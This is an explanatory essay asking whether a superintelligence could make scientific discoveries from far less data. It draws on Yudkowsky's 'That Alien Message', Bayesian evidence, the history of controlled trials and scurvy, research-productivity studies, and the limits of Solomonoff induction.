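# Could undiscovered principles of inference let a superintelligence do science with far less data?

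## What is the claim, and what would count as a principle of inference?

Inference is drawing conclusions from evidence. An *organising principle of inference* is a general rule that helps people propose, weigh or test hypotheses across many fields. A few such rules have changed what people can find out. The standard example is controlled comparison. If two groups are treated alike except for one factor, a difference in outcome is evidence that the factor caused it, whether the groups are patients, fields of wheat or batches of steel. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that scientists leave better principles unused, or have yet to find them. A *superintelligence*, a system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field, might use such principles to make discoveries from far less data than scientists expect to need.

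The answer bears on how fast an advanced AI could develop new technology and whether laboratories and clinical trials, whose pace depends on cells, patients and machines, would slow it down.

### A physics from a handful of pictures

The best-known version of the claim is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and physicists as able as Einstein are common. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a sequence whose timing lines up only for observers on Earth. Each change gives astronomers one binary digit. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when astronomers have 4,194,304 digits.

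Analysts find the structure by looking for parts of the sequence that resemble each other. Neighbouring groups of 32 digits differ in only a few places, and the sequence roughly repeats every 512 groups, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide and 256 deep. Unlike in an ordinary picture, cells resemble their neighbours more closely along one axis than along the other. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or a cellular automaton, which is an array of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. To guard against theories that merely fit the noise, gifted students build models from only the first 32 rows, and their teachers check how well those models predict the other 224.

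Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 digits rule out the leading automaton theories, and the new grid fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects. A third grid, after another decade, shows how those movements change speed and forces a large correction to the equations. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as the physicists expected. The physicists have worked out most of the alien physics from three grids, which total about 1.6 megabytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

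Yudkowsky claims that even Einstein fell "a million light-years" short of getting all he could out of his observations, and that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple.

A story cannot be evidence of how much real physicists waste, because its author decides what the grids contain, but two of its details matter. First, the civilisation uses only methods that scientists already use. Its people look for statistical dependence, prefer simple equations and test their models on held-back rows, though they have abundant talent and a decade to study each picture. Second, despite that talent, they could not decide between the two theories during the first decade, and needed 128 new digits to do so.

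One reader objected in the comments under the story that people come to the message with minds formed by a lifetime of rich sensory experience, so the grids are not their only data. The essay partly answers this by arguing that mathematicians who had never seen a solid object projected onto a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections. That may be right about the mathematics, but the answer leaves out the successful physical theories that the characters also bring. Anyone who counts how little data a discovery needed has to decide whether to include the experience and theories that came before it.

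### Measuring how much a reasoner learns

Probability theory gives a way to define "efficient". Suppose a machine has broken down and the fault has eight possible causes, with no evidence yet favouring any of them. These eight causes make up the mechanic's *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations a reasoner can consider. Each has a *prior*, its probability before a piece of evidence comes in, of 1/8. The mechanic runs a test and gets a result that four of the causes would produce and the other four could not. Each of the remaining four now has a *posterior*, its probability after the evidence, of 1/4, and this becomes its prior for the next test. Two more tests that each rule out half the remaining causes leave only one.

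| Tests run | Causes left | Probability of each | Odds of each against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 to 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | certain |

Real evidence seldom rules anything out so cleanly. More often a result is merely more probable under one hypothesis than under another, and the *likelihood ratio* says how many times more probable. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of two doubles the odds, and that much evidence is one *bit*. Had each of the mechanic's three results been only twice as probable under the true cause as under the others, its odds would have gone from 1:7 to 2:7, 4:7 and 8:7, which is a probability of 53 per cent and a long way from certainty. (People also use "bit" for a clean halving of the field. The two uses nearly agree while a hypothesis is one among very many, and come apart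 when only a few are left.)

*Data efficiency*, or sample efficiency, is how much a reasoner correctly learns per observation. It has a limit, as Yudkowsky accepts in *That Alien Message*, because one binary digit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. He argues that science falls far below that limit, and far below Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis. A commenter compared a reasoner who removes half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation to one who removes a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first finishes after 30 observations and the second after about 72. The second needs about 2.4 times as much data however many hypotheses they start with. The claim that a superintelligence could manage with a thousandth of the observations therefore implies that scientists now learn, on average,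 about a thousandth as much from each one as it would, which is a strong claim that needs its own evidence.

If the mechanic's list leaves out the real cause, three clean tests could still rule out every explanation but one, leaving the mechanic completely confident in a false explanation. Many important theorems about probabilistic reasoning do not apply when nothing in the hypothesis space resembles reality, as Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on whether AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating pace.

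### Three claims that travel together

Debates about the story tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

- The *waste claim*: scientists extract less than they could from the data they have.
- The *principle claim*: a general rule of inference, known but unused or still unknown, would close much of that gap.
- The *few-experiments claim*: a superintelligence would therefore need few or no new experiments.

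Scientists could be wasting data even if no principle of inference is missing. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a likely example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. By his account, biologists had known about CRISPR, an immune mechanism in bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could turn it into a general tool for editing genes. He infers that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting for scientists who are smarter and better at making connections. If he is right, science is short of talent and attention, and more able people using ordinary methods would relieve the shortage. But part of the CRISPR delay was a wait for data, which weakens the example. In the 1980s biologists had only an unexplained repeating sequence, and the experiments that established its role in immunity didn't come until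 the 2000s.

Even if a powerful principle of inference exists, a superintelligence could still have too few observations. Amodei points to particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. If two theories give the existing results the same probability, the likelihood ratio is one, and even the most careful analysis of those results won't change the odds between the theories. One theory may still start with better odds because it is simpler.

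Reed (2026) makes a similar objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* to the hope that AI systems could become superintelligent inside a data centre. Reed argues that improving sample efficiency, even by several orders of magnitude, achieves nothing "if the sum of relevant data is 0". Reed has in mind practical skills, such as negotiating or running a large company, which people have written about extensively while leaving few records of the task itself. Science has more relevant data, so the objection applies only in part. How far it applies depends on how often there is really no relevant data. By Yudkowsky's standard, an observation is irrelevant to a quantity only if the two have exactly zero correlation across all the worlds the reasoner thinks possible, so very little is irrelevant. But a faint correlation provides only a small fraction of a bit of information, and picking one hypothesis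 out of a billion takes about thirty bits.

A new principle might even increase the demand for experiments. Controlled comparison did, because records in which nobody had held other factors equal lost much of their value, and researchers had to collect better ones.

The few-experiments claim can rest on the amount of thinking alone, without a new rule of inference. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a milder version in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that even a civilisation of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thinking can often replace testing, in ways that good engineers already use. A good enough reasoner may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It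 may run many crude tests at once, or combine several in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards. It may also skip the test and build a device that would work if any of its ten best guesses were right.

Their example of people attacking a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and did most of the mapping in its last two years. It is a good example of speed, but it gives little support to the idea that thought can replace data, because the project still had to read the DNA and succeeded by reading it faster.

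### The jobs a principle could do

A principle of inference could help a scientist to propose hypotheses, to weigh them, or to choose what to observe next.

Proposing hypotheses may be the largest of these jobs. In another essay, *Faster Than Science*, Yudkowsky considers the roughly four billion equations that 32 binary digits can specify. If all are equally probable at first, it takes about 32 bits of evidence to bring one of them up to even odds, and ten more to make it a thousand-to-one favourite. On this account, scientists have most of the evidence they need before anyone designs the confirming experiment, yet by convention they care only whether a hypothesis passes its test, not where it came from. But the calculation assumes that the scientist starts with the whole list of equations. Real scientists start with a few candidates and some analogies to older theories, and it is hard to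 say how many bits those are worth.

The mechanic in the example is weighing hypotheses. Yudkowsky complains in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that science has no official verdict on which hypothesis is best before the experiment, so individuals must decide by their own conscience. A reasoner who follows probability theory assigns each hypothesis a definite probability both before and after the experiment. It is harder to say where the initial probabilities should come from, and the mechanic avoided that problem only because nothing favoured any of the eight causes over the others.

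The mechanic did well partly by choosing tests that each ruled out half of the remaining possible causes. A test whose result would be the same for all eight causes would have taught the mechanic nothing, and someone who sees that in advance can skip it. Yudkowsky notes that basic results in computer science suggest that a learner who asks its own questions learns at a fundamentally different rate from one who only sees answers to questions that others have asked.

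Others besides Yudkowsky make this division. Duraisamy (2025), an engineer at the University of Michigan who writes on AI in science, separates the slow generation of hypotheses from fast checks against established knowledge, and treats contact with experiment as a further need. The few-experiments claim depends on which job a proposed principle does, because better proposing and better weighing can both draw new conclusions from old records, while skill in choosing observations helps only if more observations will be made.

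### Saving data and saving everything else

Science also uses time, labour and computation, and a method that saves one of these may not save the others. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the whole trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which is only two and a half times faster. Similarly, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for its experiments if they ran at their old pace, and it would need just as many of them.

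Yudkowsky says progress in particle physics and parts of astronomy is limited by observations, because every minute on the apparatus is booked, while progress in pure mathematics is limited only by thought. Most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which he takes as a sign that researchers, not instruments, limit the pace of most science. This sign is imperfect, because cell cultures keep growing overnight.

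Participants discussed labour in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 session of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By one participant's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot take in most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first prize-winning measurements needed a flake, a substrate and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking several flawless sheets with wires in exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath. Better organisation could save scientists much duplicated effort, but they would still need to do that experiment.

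Using less data often requires more computation. The people in Yudkowsky's story can manage with only a few grids because their whole planet's best minds can study each one for ten years. This is worthwhile for them because nothing they do will make the next grid come sooner. A chemist who can run another test by the afternoon has much less reason to think for ten years first.

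## How much did the scientific method itself speed up the growth of knowledge?

The scientific method is the main precedent for the claim that a general rule of inference can speed up discovery, but it isn't a single rule. People invented its parts separately over more than five centuries and left several of them almost unused for generations.

### The parts and their dates

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, set out the best-known early programme in *Novum Organum* (1620). To find out what heat is, he listed cases where heat is present, similar cases where it is absent and cases where it varies, then rejected every explanation that did not fit them. He concluded that heat is a kind of motion, which is close to the modern view, although he had no way to measure the motion. Bacon also wanted many people to gather and pool observations.

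Starting in the 1660s, readers could check a scientific result without trusting its author. Robert Boyle described his air-pump experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them, if they could afford an air pump. In 1665 the secretary of the Royal Society in London started the *Philosophical Transactions*, one of the first two scientific journals.

The idea of controlled comparison is centuries older than its common use in medicine. In a letter of 1364, the poet Petrarch imagined a thousand men of the same age and habits who all caught the same disease. Half followed their doctors' advice and half took no medicine, and Petrarch was sure the second half would do better. Doctors did not commonly make such comparisons until the nineteenth century.

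*Blinding* means keeping patients or observers from knowing who received the treatment. *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) traces it to tests of exorcisms in the late sixteenth century. In 1784 a French royal commission led by Benjamin Franklin used it to investigate Anton Mesmer, who claimed to heal people with "animal magnetism". Blindfolded subjects felt effects when told they were being magnetized, whether or not they were. Orthodox doctors kept using blind tests on their unconventional rivals, but such tests stayed on the margins of mainstream medicine until the second half of the twentieth century.

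*Randomisation* means letting chance decide who gets which treatment. People have drawn lots for thousands of years, but the oldest known trial with random allocation dates from 1835, according to *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials* (Matthews, 2026). *Inventing the randomized double blind trial* (Stolberg, 2006) describes how it worked. Sceptics in Nuremberg numbered and shuffled 100 vials, then filled half with a homeopathic salt solution and half with distilled water. Neither the volunteers nor the people who handed out the vials knew which was which. Of the 50 volunteers who reported back, eight had felt something unusual, five after the solution and three after water. The design was nearly modern, but most of the volunteers seem to have opposed homeopathy, and they could discredit it by reporting that they had felt nothing.

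Ronald Fisher, a statistician at an English agricultural station, worked out in the 1920s why randomisation is useful. An experimenter can balance two groups for age or soil, but not for causes that nobody has thought of. Random allocation gives each of those causes an equal chance of favouring either group, so the experimenter can calculate how large a difference luck alone would produce. Furberg (1998) dates the first use of randomisation in farming research to 1926, and describes a tuberculosis trial, reported in 1931, in which one coin flip decided which of two matched groups of twelve received a gold compound. The usual landmark is the British Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. Austin Bradford Hill, its statistician, took the allocation from random numbers and hid it from the doctors who admitted patients. Chalmers, Dukan, Podolsky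 and colleagues (2011) point out in *The advent of fair treatment allocation schedules* that the trial's fame has led many historians to overlook earlier attempts at fair allocation.

### Twelve sailors on the Salisbury

The most famous early controlled comparison shows how little data a good design can need. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on the British warship *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as alike as he could find. They slept in the same part of the ship and ate the same basic diet. Lind tested six treatments on two men each, according to his own account in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753).

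| Daily treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | One man fit for duty after six days, the other the best recovered of the rest |
| A quart of cider | Somewhat better after two weeks |
| Dilute sulphuric acid | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
| Vinegar | No remarkable change |
| Sea water | No remarkable change |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | No remarkable change |

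If none of the treatments had any effect and every pair of the twelve men was equally likely to recover best, the citrus pair would come out on top one time in 66, because twelve men make 66 possible pairs. If citrus cures scurvy and the other treatments do not, that pair would come out on top almost every time. The trial therefore gave a likelihood ratio of about 66, or about six bits of evidence, from twelve men and a few days' supply of fruit.

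That figure assumes that chance assigned the treatments. Lind didn't say how he allocated them, though some writers call the trial randomised, and he put the two sickest men on sea water. Leaving those two out lowers the ratio only to 45. The trial could be this small because citrus works fast and has a large effect, and because the other men on the ship showed what happened without it. In the streptomycin trial, 4 of the 55 treated patients and 14 of the 52 others died within six months. With six patients in each group, the same difference in death rates would usually have come to one or two deaths, too few for the researchers to learn much from.

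Others had recommended citrus for scurvy long before Lind tested it. Milne (2012), in *Who was James Lind?*, notes that the explorer Richard Hawkins called oranges and lemons a sure remedy after a voyage in 1593, and that in 1617 John Woodall, surgeon-general of the East India Company, recommended lemon juice for every ship. In the terms of the previous section, Lind's comparison helped with weighing a hypothesis that others had already proposed.

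### A cure without an explanation

The Royal Navy did not adopt lemon juice on a large scale until 1795, 48 years after Lind's trial. Lind was partly to blame for the delay. Milne points out that the trial takes up four pages of a 450-page book, without a subheading, and that Lind never clearly states that citrus juice cures scurvy. He thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion with several causes, including foul air and lack of exercise. To make the juice keep at sea, he recommended evaporating it over heat into a syrup, which destroyed nearly all of the vitamin C that cures scurvy. A surgeon who tested the syrup could reasonably have concluded that citrus did not work.

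Lind's scurvy trial looks decisive mainly to readers who know about vitamins. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002), a short historical paper, argues that the disease continued to baffle Lind. Some historians doubt that he ran the trial, because his patients do not appear on the ship's sick list.

More data eventually persuaded the navy. Surgeons counted cases across whole fleets during the American War of Independence, and in the 1790s ships carrying lemon juice reached Madras free of scurvy after a nineteen-week voyage. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810, according to a 2010 essay by Maciej Cegłowski on his blog Idle Words.

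Then the navy lost the cure. In 1860 it switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, mainly to buy from British colonies. Doctors widely believed that acid cured scurvy, and limes are more acidic. But lime juice is much weaker against scurvy, and the navy's juice lost much of its strength while sitting in open tanks and running through copper pipes. Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole, and within five weeks half of his sledging party had scurvy. Some of the men who had stayed on the ship and taken their lime juice every day had it too.

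This was good evidence that the navy's lime juice did not work, but many doctors wrongly concluded that scurvy was a slow poisoning by bacteria in badly preserved meat. The theory fitted what happened on an Arctic expedition in the 1890s, when the men who ate fresh polar bear stayed well, while the ship's company, who ate old salted meat and took lime juice, fell ill. Bacteria had also recently been shown to cause cholera and tuberculosis. The expedition's physician, Reginald Koettlitz, mentioned the correct idea that preserving food removes something protective from it, but dismissed it as a delusion. He then sailed to the Antarctic with Robert Falcon Scott, whose crew threw away every doubtful tin and still developed scurvy. Doctors did not generally accept that scurvy was a vitamin deficiency until about 1920, according to *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic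 exploration* (Guly, 2011).

Koettlitz's mistake supports the claim that scientists waste some of their data. The right hypothesis and the records of several expeditions were both available. A better reasoner might have asked what fresh lemons and fresh bear meat have in common that stored lime juice lacks. But that question is easier to ask once you know the answer. As Cegłowski says, a trace substance found in limes and bear kidneys but missing from juice that has touched copper would have sounded contrived, so the hypothesis would have started with a low prior. Progress became quick because of a new way to get data. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, two researchers in Norway, produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which cannot make their own vitamin C. After that, a laboratory could test any food in weeks.

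Lind's comparison showed which of six scurvy treatments worked on one ship but not which ingredient mattered, so the navy had no reason to expect that a different fruit or a copper pipe would ruin the cure. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* likewise attributes many of the questions in the long dispute over scurvy to the lack of an explanation for why the cure worked.

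### Why did science take off?

The parts of the method spread during the same centuries as printing, better instruments and greater wealth, and scholars disagree about how much the method itself sped up the growth of knowledge.

In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens credits the scientific method with much of the growth of knowledge, and he attributes its success to a social rule. Under what he calls the iron rule, scientists must settle their disputes by empirical testing, and only empirical evidence counts in their published arguments. In private they may favour a theory because it is beautiful or suits their religion. Strevens thinks the rule came so late because it seems irrational to exclude considerations that might be relevant. The rule motivates scientists to spend years on tedious measurements because they cannot win by philosophical argument, and small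 differences in those measurements separate theories that had looked equally good.

If Strevens is right, the precedent of the scientific method gives little support to the claim that a superintelligence would need few experiments, because the iron rule worked by getting people to collect far more data than they otherwise would have. The rule also makes scientists leave some of what they know out of their arguments. A superintelligence might not need a rule to motivate it to collect data, and could use everything it knew, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends. But the rule's past success would then be no evidence that a superintelligence could do without the measurements.

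Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, emphasises institutions. He separates knowledge of why things work from knowledge of how to do them, and argues that progress began to sustain itself in eighteenth-century Europe when each kind started to improve the other. Scholars wrote to one another across borders and earned their reputations by publishing, and craftsmen could learn what the scholars knew. Nobody could explain why lemon juice prevented scurvy, and the navy could not keep the remedy working when the supply changed. The blogger cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, applies Mokyr's account to AI and objects that Amodei's forecasts ignore how people organise and share what they learn. A machine that had read every published paper would need less help from libraries and letters, but it would still depend on researchers to report their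 failed experiments.

Printing gave astronomers identical copies of tables to compare and correct, as the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein stressed. There is also a strong case that instruments sped up discovery, because some of the greatest early discoveries relied on them and came before Bacon's book. Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter through a telescope in 1610. Johannes Kepler had published all three of his laws of planetary motion by 1619, using Tycho Brahe's unusually precise measurements. Wealth paid for the instruments and gave people time to use them.

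Nobody can rerun European history with the printing press but without the scientific method. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta suggests a closer approximation than we have now, which is to have populations of AI agents do research under different conditions and compare the results. He expects the conditions to matter a lot, and thinks the largest changes in scientific thinking have depended as much on who gets to do science and what they are rewarded for as on method.

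The philosopher Paul Feyerabend denied that there was a single scientific method to credit. In *Against Method* (1975), he argued that scientists have at some time broken every rule that philosophers have proposed for them, and that progress required breaking them. His main example was Galileo, who defended a moving Earth even though a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, which people took as proof that the Earth stands still. Galileo also relied on a telescope whose workings nobody could yet properly explain. This is a good argument against any rule that all scientists must always obey, but it is weaker against controlled comparison, which only has to help in most of the cases where people use it.

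### Undiscovered or merely unused?

The history above includes about half a dozen principles, from Petrarch's imagined comparison in 1364 to Fisher's work in the 1920s. That count depends on how finely one divides them, so the delays between first idea and routine use are more informative.

| Practice in medicine | Early idea or use | Routine use | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | 1364 | Late 1800s | 500 years |
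| Blinding | Late 1500s | After 1950 | 350 years |
| Random allocation | 1835 | After 1948 | Over 100 years |

Roman doctors had the material means to run a randomized trial. An army doctor with forty feverish soldiers could have drawn lots to choose half of them for treatment, then counted the survivors in each group.

Matthews describes several obstacles to randomisation. Nineteenth-century doctors who wanted a fair trial usually gave the new treatment to every second patient, perhaps because patients could see that this was fair. Many doctors also resented statisticians who interfered with their judgement. And people confused alternation with random allocation. The Danish physician Johannes Fibiger called for "randomly selected patients" in his 1898 trial of a diphtheria serum, but gave the serum to everyone admitted on alternate days. Even Hill's 1937 textbook offered alternation as an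 example of random allocation. Four years earlier, he had reviewed a pneumonia trial in which doctors got round the alternation by putting older patients in the untreated group, so as not to waste serum on them. In the late 1970s, nearly a quarter of trials in the care of newborns and their mothers still used alternation or similar methods.

Yudkowsky blames scientists' attitudes for delays of this kind. In his short story *The Failures of Eld Science*, a teacher in a future society says that physicists spent thirty years confused about quantum theory because they found it acceptable to take that long. He says that a month of sixteen-hour days contains 28,800 minutes, enough for 5,760 new ideas at five minutes each, and that no problem needs that many. Low expectations may explain part of the wait for randomisation, but they explain less of the wait for lemon juice, since the navy was often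 at war and losing its crews to scurvy.

These histories are better evidence that known principles go unused than that others remain undiscovered. Somebody had thought of comparison, blinding and random allocation long before most researchers adopted them, and a superintelligence could adopt a neglected practice at once. Fisher's explanation of why randomisation works is the best example here of a new principle, and it came about three centuries after Bacon although it needed no new equipment. We cannot tell from history how many principles remain undiscovered, because the record includes only those that people found.

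### Did later principles bring smaller gains?

By the best-known measurements, researchers today get less done than their predecessors did. If each new principle had made science much more productive, they should be getting far more done. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), divided the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers. For the United States economy, the result had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by half about every thirteen years, because the number of researchers had grown 23-fold while productivity growth slowed. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

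Other economists question what these figures measure. Thomas Philippon (2022) argues that productivity has always grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, a falling percentage is normal and much of the apparent decline disappears. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. They argue that the weakness is in the part of firms' growth unrelated to patents. But firms can file more patents without having better ideas, so the question remains open.

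Neither side's numbers isolate the effect of method. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model scientific productivity as the product of four skills: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. A better rule for testing could double the last factor, but productivity would still fall if the product of the other three fell by more than half, which could happen if earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

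Medicine took up randomisation more thoroughly than any other field, yet Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This was partly because regulators began to demand proof that drugs worked. Registering trials in advance, a more recent principle, also reduced the number of apparent successes. Since 2000, researchers running large American heart-disease trials have had to register which outcome they will judge the treatment by, so they can no longer pick a flattering one afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 such trials published before 2000 reported a benefit, against 2 of 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, including the standard of ordinary care, but some of the earlier benefits were probably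 never real, and a count of discoveries would have included them.

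## What is the least data an ideal reasoner would need?

We can't learn from history how little data people could have managed with, because they were limited to the methods they had. To study that question, theorists imagine a reasoner with unlimited computing power that considers every explanation a computer could work through. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, described such a reasoner in 1964. His method is now called *Solomonoff induction*, and *That Alien Message* uses it as the ideal to measure Einstein against.

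### Every program that fits the data

The method treats all observations as one string of binary digits, and each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a string. It has four steps:

1. Take every possible program in some chosen programming language.
2. Throw out each program whose output does not begin with the digits observed so far.
3. Give each surviving program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that one extra bit halves the weight.
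4. To predict the next digit, add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1 next. Each digit's share of the total is its probability.

Suppose that the data so far are 0101010101 and that only four programs survive. (In reality infinitely many would, and the lengths here are invented.)

| Program | Length in bits | Relative weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 | 1,024 | 0 |
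| Repeat 01 five times, then print 1s | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Print these ten stored digits, then 0s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Print these ten stored digits, then 1s | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The programs that print 0 next have 1,025 of the 1,042 units of weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 98.4 per cent. If a 1 comes next instead, it rules out the first and third programs, and the second becomes by far the most probable.

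This is Bayesian inference with a particular prior, which comes from counting programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) starts by treating all programs of some great length as equally likely. Suppose that length is 20 bits. A computer running a 10-bit program ignores whatever follows it, so 1,024 different 20-bit strings run the first program in the table, which is 10 bits long. Only 16 run the second, which is 16 bits long. Shorter programs get more weight because more strings run them. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

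### A limit on total error

Suppose that a computable process produces the data, perhaps with some randomness. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes this process. Before each digit arrives, take the probability that the mixture of programs gives to a particular digit, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these squares have a limited total, however long the predictions go on. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the limit as

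total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347, so if K is 1,000 the total is at most about 347. When the reasoner gives even odds to a digit that was in fact certain, its error is one half, which adds a quarter to the total when squared. It can therefore do this at most 1,386 times, even if it makes a trillion predictions.

When the process involves no randomness, a short argument gives a limit of this kind. The true program starts with a weight of at least 2 to the power of minus 1,000. Each time the mixture favours the wrong digit, the reasoner discards the programs that predicted it, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than one and can't fall below the weight of the true program, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The mechanic used the same method on the broken machine, but with a far shorter list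 of causes.

The result is impressive because the limit does not grow with the length of the data, and no one has to tell the reasoner what kind of pattern to look for. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, it would eventually learn to predict a sequence made from every 74th digit of π. It can also learn from partly random data. If every second digit of a sequence comes from π and the rest are random, the reasoner comes to predict the digits of π with near certainty and assigns a probability of one in ten to each possible value of the random digits. The limit counts only the error beyond what someone who knew the true process would make. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes a related result, in which the average extra loss per symbol shrinks as observations accumulate.

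One binary digit can supply at most one bit of evidence on average, so a reasoner starting from nothing would need about a thousand well-chosen digits to pick out a 1,000-bit program. That is 125 bytes, less than a single text message. The idea that a superintelligence could think of general relativity while watching an apple fall relies on comparing program length with the amount of data in this way, because the laws of physics are compact and even a poor video contains millions of bits.

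But the theorem does not determine when the errors happen. The world may behave simply for a million observations and then change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the reasoner's confidence in the right digit can approach certainty more slowly than any computable function. The reasoner even gives an exception a higher probability after 1,000,000 identical digits than after 982,093, because a program that breaks the pattern at a round number is shorter. So 347 is a ceiling on total error, but we can't infer from it how many observations the reasoner needs to learn the law.

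### Why the guarantee is weaker than it looks

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A program that has printed nothing for a year might still print the observed data tomorrow, so nobody can finish listing the programs that match the data.

No computable method can offer the same guarantee. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a critical overview, gives a simple version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the next digit that the predictor rates less likely. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. The argument applies even to a superintelligence. It is less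 worrying than it sounds, because the program that generates the sequence contains a copy of the predictor. Natural processes are unlikely to contain such a copy, though an intelligent opponent might.

K is usually much larger than the length of the laws of nature, because the program has to print what one observer sees and so also needs starting conditions and directions for finding the observer. Singling out one atom among the roughly 10^80 in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, and starting conditions can take far more. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one detailed picture forever. Its law is trivial, but the picture takes about a million bits to describe, so the limit on total error is about 347,000. An ideal reasoner who had seen the picture once would make very few further errors, so here the limit greatly overstates future error. The relevant length from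 then on is that of the shortest program *given* what the reasoner has already seen, and *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* develops limits based on this kind of length.

The choice of programming language also matters. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator program, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to K. If the translator is 10,000 bits long, a K of 1,000 can become 11,000, which raises the limit from 347 to about 3,812. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a bad enough language can make the limit as large as you like. The translator's length stops mattering with endless data, but it can matter more than the data when there is very little, which is the situation that claims about superintelligence concern. If someone made the equations of general relativity a one-word command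 in the language, the reasoner would consider them almost at once, but only because the designer already knew them.

Defenders answer that some languages are more natural than others. Sterkenburg replies that any argument for a particular language has to come from outside the theory, because the theorem holds for every language. He also doubts that the preference for simplicity contributes much to the guarantee. The guarantee holds because the reasoner never gives the true process a weight of zero, and one can describe the same family of predictors without mentioning short programs.

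The theorem also covers only the stream of data that the reasoner observes. A perfect predictor of a household's electricity meter could predict when the kettle will go on without being able to tell what anyone in the house is reading. Good prediction also doesn't show what would happen if somebody interfered, which scientists usually want to know. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but if nobody has ever pushed the needle, a record of its readings provides no direct test of whether pushing it would bring rain.

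### Limits that thinking cannot remove

Some limits apply to every reasoner, even one with unlimited computing power. The simplest limit concerns irrelevant data. *Mutual information*, written I(H; D), is the average number of bits by which data D reduce uncertainty about a hypothesis H.

If I(H; D) = 0, then P(H given D) = P(H).

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of a person who has three siblings and says that the first is male and the second is female. No intelligence could work out the third sibling's sex from that. Family photographs might reveal it, but they would be new data.

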